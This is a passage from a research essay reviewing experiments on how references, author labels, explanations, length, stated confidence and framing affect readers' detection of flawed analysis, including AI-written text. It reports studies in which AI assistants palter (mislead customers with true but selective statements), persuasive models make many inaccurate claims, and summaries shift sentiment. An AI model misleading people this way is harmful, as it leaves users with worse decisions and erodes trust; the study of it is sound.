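Reviewers may not have read the reference lists. The references that passed review at NeurIPS include papers by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and by "Firstname Lastname", and others have identifiers that end in "XXXX". These look obviously fake, so they can't have passed by seeming real. They suggest that the more convincing fabrications also got through because reviewers didn't read the lists.

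The papers may also have deserved acceptance. Counting false references doesn't show that a paper's conclusions are wrong. The research-integrity scholar Mohammad Hosseini, quoted in Retraction Watch, makes the related complaint that the *Lancet* letter didn't separate references that matter to a paper's findings from incidental ones. He thinks that real sources cited inaccurately or selectively are a bigger problem, and nobody can yet detect those at scale. A real paper that doesn't support a claim gives readers no more reason to trust it than an invented paper would.

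If false references sway reviewers, the effect is too weak to show up in rejection rates. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at a large preprint site had rejected, and found that untraceable references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted ones. Careless manuscripts have other faults, so false references could still help a paper that is otherwise the same.

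A false reference can also mislead a reader without acting as a cue. Suppose the memo says that a trial with 2,000 patients found that reminders cut missed appointments by a third, and cites a trial that never took place. An official who believes this is misled by false evidence, and she would be just as misled if the memo had described the trial without a reference. A study can show that references work as a cue only if it finds that they raise acceptance of claims they don't support.

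The researcher could therefore write three versions of the reminder memo, one with no references, one with 12 real references, and one with 12 invented references in the same places and format. The references would be attached only to background statements, such as "Missed appointments cost clinics money". Each version would contain the same faulty inference about the ten clinics and would be paired with a sound memo that had matching references. None of the references would help a reader decide whether the inference holds.

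If readers accept memos with real references more often than memos without them, the references are acting as a cue. If memos with invented references do equally well, readers aren't checking whether the sources exist. As in the fluency test, the researcher should record who opens the table on page five, and also who opens a reference. A long reference list might also raise false acceptance by using up readers' time, in which case fewer of them would reach the table. It could instead make readers more careful, since people who see sources tend to rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers.

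A researcher could test whether readers treat references as proof of the author's diligence by telling half of them that a program added the references after the author had finished writing. Those readers could then no longer judge from the references how much the author had read. If references raise acceptance of the analysis only among readers who weren't told this, they probably work by making the author seem well read.

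### Labels that name a human author

The evidence is much better for the third cue, a statement about who wrote the text. Nahar and colleagues had 505 American adults each read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained one of eight common fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and said how confident they were.

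The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of about 100. Four groups each read a different statement about the source of all the comments: a human, AI, a human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance. The fifth read nothing about the source. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI, so the labels gave no information about quality.

| What readers learned about the source | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
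|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Readers rated sound comments about the same under every label. But when they believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, they rated the fallacious ones nearly a point higher than readers who saw no label did. Since the ratings of sound comments had room to rise too, this is evidence that these readers were worse at telling fallacious comments from sound ones. Few studies of cues provide such evidence. The comments came from 48 articles, so the finding isn't limited to a handful of texts. The result was the same when the researchers used a statistical model designed for rating scales, and when they excluded everyone who misremembered the label.

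Readers were about as confident about fallacious comments with the human label (3.79 on average) as without a label (3.82). But the two groups who thought the comments were mainly human work spent less time on them, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others, or six seconds less per comment. This fits the idea that they checked less, but the researchers didn't control reading time, and people who see nothing wrong with a comment may just move on sooner.

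People took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had checked AI's ideas. Only the first label raised their ratings of fallacies. If the same holds in an office, the official would read an analysis less critically if it were labelled "drafted by our analyst with AI support", but not if it were labelled "drafted by AI and checked by our analyst".

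The group that saw no label judged the fallacies as strictly as the group that had been told AI wrote them. This is harder to explain, because most people would presumably assume that a person had written a comment under a news story. These readers may have suspected AI anyway, or the explicit statement "All comments are written by a human" may reassure people more than their own assumption does. Comparing the readers in this group who guessed "human" with those who guessed "AI" would give a first indication.

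The effect is also surprisingly large for a single sentence of instructions, which is a reason to replicate it before relying on its size. The participants were online workers judging short comments on uncontroversial topics. They had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half the comments were fallacious, so they were looking harder for errors than an official reading a memo would be.

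### Three models as judges

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments, labels and scales to three language models. The table shows the models' average ratings next to the human ones.

| Judge | Fallacious: no label | Fallacious: human label | Fallacious: AI label | Sound: no label | Sound: human label | Sound: AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
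| GPT-5.2 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

The human label raised the models' ratings of fallacious comments by at most 0.11, whereas it raised people's ratings by 0.95. No difference between two labels was statistically significant for any of the models. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as expert evaluators, made them stricter but barely changed the labels' effect.

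Labels may have some effect on the models, though. All three gave their lowest of these ratings to comments with the AI label, whether the comments were sound or fallacious, and the overall effect of labels across the models was significant. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered ratings more for sound comments (0.21 to 0.29 points) than for fallacious ones (0.02 to 0.14), so this slight bias against AI text doesn't help the models find errors. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which labels affected how far models reported trusting a text.

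The models were steadier, but none of them, under any label, separated sound from fallacious comments by as much as people who saw no label. Those people separated them by 1.47 points, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 1.34. The comparison is rough because it uses rating points rather than d′, and judges may use the scale differently. But it suggests that removing a human label could help a reader as much as giving the task to one of these models.

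The models also made different mistakes from people, who were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while the models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A model could therefore catch some fallacies that a person misses, even if it is no better overall. All three models were more confident than the human readers, including about fallacious comments, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which of their verdicts to trust.

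### What AI labels do

Readers judged text labelled as AI-written more critically than text labelled as human-written, but the difference came from the human label, which made them less critical. Readers who saw the AI label rated fallacies at 2.53, and those who saw no label rated them at 2.40. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.52), and if anything it suggests that the AI label made readers slightly less critical.

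If a rule required a label on every AI-written memo in the health department, the official might assume that a memo without one was a colleague's own work and treat it as readers treated comments with the human label. This is speculation, because Nahar and colleagues didn't test what readers infer from a missing label when other texts have one, but it would be easy to test.

AI labels lowered belief even in true headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. In the fallacy experiment, they made little difference to sound comments, which scored 3.81 with the label and 3.87 without. This might be because readers can check a comment's logic by reading it, but can't tell from a headline alone whether the event took place, so they have to go by the source. A policy memo requires both kinds of judgment. The official can judge whether the table supports the conclusion, but she has to take the figures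 in it on trust. An AI label might make her doubt accurate figures without helping her see the faulty inference.

In other experiments, AI labels made no difference or made people more trusting. A 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues, which Nahar and colleagues cite, states its result in its title: *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks were numerical, such as estimating a weight from a photograph or forecasting a song's popularity, and people may reasonably expect a computer to be good at those. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

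An AI label makes readers apply what they already believe about AI and the task. If they think AI calculates well but argues badly, the label will raise their trust in the memo's numbers and lower their trust in its reasoning. An experiment on AI labels should therefore measure trust in each kind of claim separately, and results from headlines or song forecasts may not hold for the memo.

### The missing experiment on named authors

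A byline gives a reader much more information than the label "Written by a human". A name with a title suggests particular knowledge, and it also gives an official reading a memo someone to blame if the memo is wrong. She might check less because she thinks the author is competent, or because she thinks errors are his responsibility. The fallacy experiment had no named authors and can't distinguish between these explanations.

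A researcher could give the reminder memo, in its sound and unsound versions, one of four descriptions:

| Description | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No author | Nothing |
| "Written by a member of staff" | A human author |
| "Written by Daniel Reyes, senior epidemiologist" | A name and relevant expertise |
| "Written by Daniel Reyes, senior epidemiologist, who is answerable for any errors" | Explicit responsibility |

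She should use many names, because readers might react to the age or background that a single name suggests. If possible, she should also get permission to use the names of the readers' real colleagues, and assign those names to memos at random. An official may have read Reyes's work for years and have good grounds to trust it, whereas an invented epidemiologist has no record. Random assignment makes his name unrelated to the memo's quality, so any extra acceptance of the flawed versions measures the harm his name could do when the analysis isn't really his.

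It is already common for employees to have a model write a memo and then send it under their own names, so readers see a human author whether or not the employee checked any of it. To find out how much this matters, a researcher could take such memos and either remove the name or replace it with an accurate account of who did what. If readers then find more of the errors without rejecting more of the sound memos, the byline was helping to hide the errors.

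## Explanations, length and stated confidence

Most analysis also includes reasons. The reminder memo might include the explanation that the messages worked because they reached patients the day before an appointment, when people could still rearrange their plans. Reasons should help the official check the memo, because she can ask whether they are true and whether they support the conclusion. But they can also make her readier to accept the memo without helping her check it. She may take them as proof that somebody reasoned their way to the conclusion. They may keep her from thinking of other explanations, such as a fall in missed appointments across the whole county. Or the memo may contain so many claims that she never gets to the one that matters.

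### Reasons written after the answer

People often read an explanation as an account of how the writer reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. One participant who disagreed said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

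A model can write reasons for almost any answer. To prepare their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each question was correct and why the incorrect answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph of reasons both times. The explanations in the experiment therefore couldn't show how anyone had reached the answers.

In that experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Half of Theta's answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to real and mostly accurate sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once. The last two columns below show d′ and c, calculated from the published rates.

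| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. With or without sources, c fell by about 0.25, which means more acceptance bias, while the changes in d′ were small enough to be chance. The paper also reports a significant interaction, in which explanations made people more accurate when Theta was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But anything that increased agreement with Theta would have that effect, so the interaction isn't evidence that explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

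The d′ values are so low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. On such questions the wrong answer tends to seem more plausible. Participants therefore had so little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones that explanations could hardly reduce it, and the experiment can't rule out that explanations would do so among better-informed readers.

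Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so participants found the explanations for wrong answers as good as those for right ones. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%. This is better evidence than any in the fluency research that a feature of a text discourages further inquiry, although participants knew they wouldn't see a reply to their questions.

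None of this shows that people agreed because they took the explanations as proof of reasoning. A researcher could test that by telling half the participants the truth, that ChatGPT wrote each explanation to defend an answer someone had given it. If explanations raised agreement less in that half, the other participants were probably treating them as a record of how Theta had worked out the answer.

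### Sources and contradictions

Sources helped participants tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one, and they slightly raised agreement with right answers. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no sources. Participants chose whether to open a source, so part of the gap between 37% and 24% may come from differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

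Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with those three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations and 73% for wrong answers with no explanation.

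Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's output rather than planting them, so the three questions may have been easier. Comparing how people answered the same questions without an explanation would help show whether they were. The 70% is still striking because the contradiction was inside a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words. The reminder memo has the same kind of error, but the official has to connect a conclusion on the first page with a table on the fifth.

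### Longer answers and more confident wording

Theta's explanations varied little in length, and none included a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied both length and stated confidence. In their first experiment, 122 people read explanations that three models had written without any instructions about style, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Their judgments distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, while the models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that readers didn't get from the explanations. As in the Theta experiment, each model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

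In the second experiment, 179 other people read AI answers in nine styles. Each answer began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers with no explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

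An extra hundred words of explanation made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data favoured no difference over some difference by about four to one.

These readers were poorly placed to judge the content, though. On the multiple-choice questions, they were right about as often as the model whose answers they saw (51% and 52% for one model, 45% and 47% for another). When they overruled a model, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A reader who knows the subject might get more from a long explanation. The experiment also doesn't isolate length, because the researchers produced the short explanations by asking for as few words as possible, which left them with fewer claims than the long ones.

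People also trusted answers less when they were worded as "somewhat sure" rather than "sure", and less again when they were worded as "not sure". But these versions differed in more than wording. The researchers had asked the models to explain why they weren't sure, so the longer "not sure" versions often included reasons for doubt. One gave the correct answer, that two carts have the same velocity after sticking together, followed by an argument that their velocities might differ. Comparing only the bare statements of confidence, without explanations, would isolate the effect of the wording.

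Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probability. They reused their existing judgments, keeping only those where the two happened to match, such as confident wording with a high probability or doubtful wording with a low one. Among these judgments, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "high" and "low" that worked best on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. For one model, however, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65, up from 0.59 with ordinary explanations. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right answer. That knowledge could still help the official, who can send a doubtful memo back, but only if the memo's wording tracks its accuracy.

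A workshop paper suggests that readers catch errors best when explanations are of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a standard critical-thinking test, such as whether an argument depends on a particular assumption. Eight answers were correct, and the researchers had planted an error in each of the other seven.

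| Length of answer | Wrong answers that people rejected | 95% confidence interval | Right answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 12.7% to 42.2% | 71.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36.2% to 71.3% | 81.1% |
| Long | 30.7% | 16.9% to 49.1% | 79.5% |

These figures give a d′ of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. Length may not explain the much better discrimination on medium answers, because Friedman and colleagues didn't assign the lengths. GPT-5's answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and they sorted them into thirds afterwards. Every question therefore had an answer of only one length, and there were just over two wrong answers per length on average. One or two easy questions in the medium group could have produced the whole pattern. Even if length had no effect, the medium group would have come out best about one time in three.

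The errors were also unusual, because the researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the final "yes" or "no". A reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with what came before. Some participants noticed this, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well readers catch mistakes in the reasoning itself. An answer of 150 words is also "long" only compared with the others, and would fill less than half a page of the memo.

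### More claims than anyone will check

A longer text usually makes more claims, and research on political persuasion suggests that the claims matter more than the length. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values.

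Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted them by 8.3. The researchers also counted 466,769 checkable claims. Strategies that led to more of these claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

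The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other strategies, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

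The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. One model, when told to make information up, made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. False claims may be a by-product of making a lot of claims.

It's also unclear how much of the persuasion came from the number of claims, because the researchers randomised the models' instructions, not the claims. In another part of the study, a second model picked whichever draft reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points in the open-source models but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those 2.32 points, so something else about the replies must have persuaded people too.

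A later preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), offers a stronger test. AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters had originally written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the debaters who had practised fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

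The limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. When the researchers put claims and words into the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. With practice, the debaters made 54% more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, but the increase was fewer than two claims per conversation.

Many of these policy positions have no right answer, so being persuaded of one doesn't necessarily mean missing an error. But the preprint also reports that people hardly noticed false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

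The findings may not carry over fully to a memo, which the official can read at her own pace. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters in conversation. Each claim might make the case slightly more convincing, a longer list might be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. If people were only counting, the effect should have faded quickly, because attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, so there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

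A large number of claims can also hide an error. If one claim in a memo is false and the official has ten minutes to check claims at random, the official is less likely to check the false one when the memo contains more claims.

| Claims in the memo | Time to check one | Claims checked in ten minutes | Chance of checking the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 minutes | 5 | 42% |
| 37 | 2 minutes | 5 | 14% |
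| 37 | 15 seconds | All 37 | 100% |

The first two rows use the claim counts from the limited and unlimited AI. A reader who can tell which claims the conclusion depends on will do better, because she can check those first. The last row shows that a long list does no harm if each claim is quick enough to check.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

That last row is the basis of the main argument for explanations. Working out whether 8,633 is prime takes a while, but if someone explains that it isn't because it equals 89 × 97, you can check with one multiplication. The memo could likewise say "Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% with reminders, and by the same amount without them (table, page five)". The official could check that in seconds and see that the conclusion doesn't follow. A sentence about how the brain remembers appointments gives her nothing to compare with the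 clinics' figures. On this view, explanations help when they point to something the reader can check, and participants in the Theta experiment did better when they had sources to open.

The closest test with experts is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to a single diagnosis.

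| | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

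The bottom row only weakly supports that conclusion. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with almost none. They did better with step-by-step explanations partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format, and partly because they followed its right diagnoses slightly more often. This advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. That comparison leaves out many cases where the format could have made a difference, so it doesn't settle the question either.

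Still, the step-by-step explanations didn't make radiologists more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, whereas those in the Theta experiment did make people more likely to accept wrong answers. One plausible guess is that the radiologists had the scan and the training to check each step against it, while Theta's readers often had neither the knowledge nor the sources to check what they read. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways that could explain the results.

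The list of five diagnoses may show how an explanation crowds out a reader's own alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses because the list looks complete. Length can't be the main reason physicians followed so many wrong diagnoses in this format, because the step-by-step explanations were nearly as long. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, but in three of those the right one was further down the list, so the list can't have kept it from the physicians' attention. The cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between formats, and there were only four in the step-by-step group. To test crowding out directly, a researcher could take lists that include the right diagnosis, remove it from a random half of them, and ask physicians to write down every possibility they considered. If the lists crowd out alternatives, physicians who see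 a list without the right diagnosis should think of it less often than physicians who see no list.

### An experiment that separates the four features

None of these studies varied length, the number of claims, the ease of checking and stated confidence separately. A researcher could do so by building each memo from interchangeable parts.

| Feature | One version | Other version | How to keep the rest the same |
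|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 250 words | 500 words | The extra sentences make no claims that anyone could check |
| Number of claims | 4 | 12 | The extra claims are true but irrelevant to the conclusion, and filler makes up the length |
| Ease of checking | Each claim has a link to the figures behind it | The same links appear at the end in no particular order | The evidence and the number of words are identical |
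| Stated confidence | "I am sure of this conclusion." | "I am not sure of this conclusion." | The conclusion has the same wording, and neither version gives reasons for doubt |

An irrelevant claim in the reminder memo might be that the ten clinics sent 41,000 messages last year. Such claims aren't evidence that the reminders worked, so if adding them makes readers more likely to accept the memo, the readers aren't responding to better evidence.

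The four features make 16 combinations, and each memo would appear in every combination, in both a sound and an unsound form. The researcher would time a separate group as they checked every claim, to confirm that the links save time. The main group would make an ordinary decision about each memo within a realistic time limit, and the researcher would record which links they opened.

If length only makes readers more accepting, the longer memos will raise acceptance of both sound and unsound conclusions without changing d′. If extra claims hide errors by using up the reader's time, they should lower d′ when the links are at the end of the memo, but have little effect when each claim has its own link. In that case, readers should also open the link to the decisive figures less often when there are 12 claims. If 12 claims raise acceptance even among readers who have opened that link, readers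 are probably treating the number of claims as a cue to accept the conclusion.

Testing the four features requires about 2,150 judgments, or 270 readers with eight memos each, by the same calculation as for the fluency experiment. Testing whether links cancel the effect of extra claims requires about 6,100 judgments from 760 readers because it tests an interaction. This figure assumes that the researcher names the interaction in advance as her main hypothesis.

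Random confidence statements test whether readers respond to the wording. They can't show whether accurate wording would help, because "I am sure" is as common in unsound memos as in sound ones. To test this benefit, which Steyvers and colleagues could only simulate, the researcher could add a group whose memos include "I am sure" mostly when the conclusion is sound, and tell these readers how often that is so. If d′ rises in this group, readers can use accurate statements of a model's uncertainty.

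## Framing, selection and omission

Links to the evidence help the official only if the memo makes a claim that the evidence contradicts. Suppose the reminder memo never mentions causes. It reports that ten clinics began sending reminders in January, that their missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% over the year, and that most patients liked the messages. Then it recommends reminders for every clinic. The official could open every link, confirm every figure and still conclude that the reminders worked.

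The memo misleads her through its choice of facts, their wording and order, and what it compares them with. None of its claims are false, so checking them one by one won't help. Fluent prose or a long reference list, by contrast, might discourage her from checking a claim that is false.

### Five kinds of framing

| Kind | Example from the reminder memo |
|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | "Missed appointments fell by 30%" or "Attendance rose by 7.5%" |
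| Emphasis | The fall at the ten clinics is on page one, and the same fall elsewhere is on page five |
| Choice of comparison | The memo compares the ten clinics with the year before, not with the other clinics |
| Omission | The table for the other clinics is missing |
| Accepting the asker's premise | The director asked why the reminders had worked, and the memo lists reasons |

Both wordings in the first row describe the same change, because when missed appointments fall from 20% to 14%, attendance rises from 80% to 86%. The kinds overlap, since choosing one comparison for a memo usually means leaving out another. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses "framing" more narrowly, for changes in presentation that don't alter the facts, and criticises research on language models for confusing these with persuasion and with changes to the facts.

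The kinds are still worth telling apart because a reader has to correct for each differently. She can convert one wording into the other with arithmetic, and she can correct for emphasis by reading to the end. If the table is missing, she has to look outside the memo. If only that table distinguishes a programme that works from one that doesn't, a reader who relies on the memo alone can't tell the two apart (her d′ is zero), whatever her training.

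*Paltering* means misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investment assistant that tells a customer a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out its high risks. The paper's definition requires an intention to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can have one, but the customer is equally misinformed either way.

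They also measured the harm. Customers chose products with help from an AI assistant that had information about the products' features, while they could see only the prices. When the assistant paltered, how well the choices suited the customers fell by 0.49 on the study's scale. Unverified claims were associated with a similar loss of 0.58. After RLHF, which also made paltering more common, the loss associated with paltering was 0.89, while the loss for unverified claims hardly changed. But the study did not assign paltering at random, so paltering may not have caused the whole loss. Assistants may palter most when no product has the feature the customer wants, and then the customer will choose badly in any case.

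### Halving a risk of 2 in 1,000

Suppose 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke over five years, and a drug cuts this to 1 in 1,000. A report can say that the drug "halves the risk" or that it leads to "one fewer case per 1,000". The first is the *relative* reduction, (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. The second is the *absolute* reduction, 2/1,000 − 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. So 1,000 people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke. Of the other 999, 998 wouldn't have had a stroke anyway, and one has a stroke despite the drug.

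If the risk of stroke falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, "halves the risk" and "one fewer case per 1,000" are both true, but they give the reader different information. "Halves the risk" would also be true of a fall from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, which prevents a hundred times as many strokes, and "one fewer case per 1,000" would also be true of a fall from 500 to 499. A reader needs both statements to work out the original risk, because 2 is the only number that halves when it falls by one.

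Now suppose that the drug also causes serious bleeding.

| Cases per 1,000 people | Without the drug | With the drug | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2 | 1 | Halved | 1 fewer |
| Serious bleeding | 1 | 4 | Quadrupled | 3 more |

The drug causes three cases of bleeding for each stroke it prevents. It may still be worth taking if the strokes are much worse than the bleeding, but a report that leaves out the bleeding gives the reader no reason to compare them. A report that includes the bleeding can also mislead, by giving the benefit as a relative risk and the harm as an absolute one: "The drug halves the risk of stroke, with only three extra cases of bleeding per 1,000." A fact-checker who marked each claim true or false would pass all of these reports.

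### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment on equivalent wording comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People chose between two responses to a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. According to *CoBRA* (2025), people tended to prefer the certain option when the problem described its result as "200 will be saved", and were more willing to gamble when it described the same result as "400 will die". According to *CogBias* (2026), a 1998 review by Kühberger found that such effects are robust and moderate in size.

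Nobody in that experiment made an identifiable mistake, since a reasonable person could choose either option. The inconsistency shows up only when a researcher compares people who read different wordings, and an official who reads one version of a memo can't make that comparison.

More information may weaken the framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students made similar choices but could first open cards with further details. When they had opened one card or none, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between the gain and loss wordings. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. However, the students decided how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been less susceptible to wording in the first place. Each topic also appeared in only one wording, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate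 from that of the topic. The cards did not reliably remove the effect in the language models in the same study, two of which kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. An official who asks a second model to check a memo may therefore get an answer influenced by the memo's wording.

Wording may also affect what people think at first more than how they respond to evidence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that people expressed more support for penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs when the statement they rated was worded in favour. But the wording had no significant effect on how much they later changed their minds on any topic in the study.

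### What changes when a model summarises

In these experiments, researchers wrote the frames. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models introduce a frame on their own. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases.

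Most of these changes were to or from neutral. Averaged over the four models and both kinds of text, about 1.5% of summaries turned a positive source negative or a negative one positive, which is roughly one in 15 of the changes. Some of the other changes may be classification noise. In an example from the paper, a customer likes a tablet's apps but complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and says he is returning it. The summary covers most of this, including the return. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a person could reasonably call both negative.

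Summaries also followed the beginning of a text more closely than the middle in about 6% of cases. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the published version, gives this figure as 10.12%. Telling one model not to alter the sentiment or introduce framing bias had little effect. Its rate of changed classifications rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

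AI summaries can be more or less positive than their sources, depending on the material. In Alessa's data, the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral, so those summaries undersold the products. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of hotel reviews, found that AI summaries were more positive than the reviews, by 0.23 on average and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. A tendency towards bland wording could explain part of both results, because it would make good products sound worse and bad hotels sound better. If so, readers couldn't correct for it by assuming that AI summaries are always too positive.

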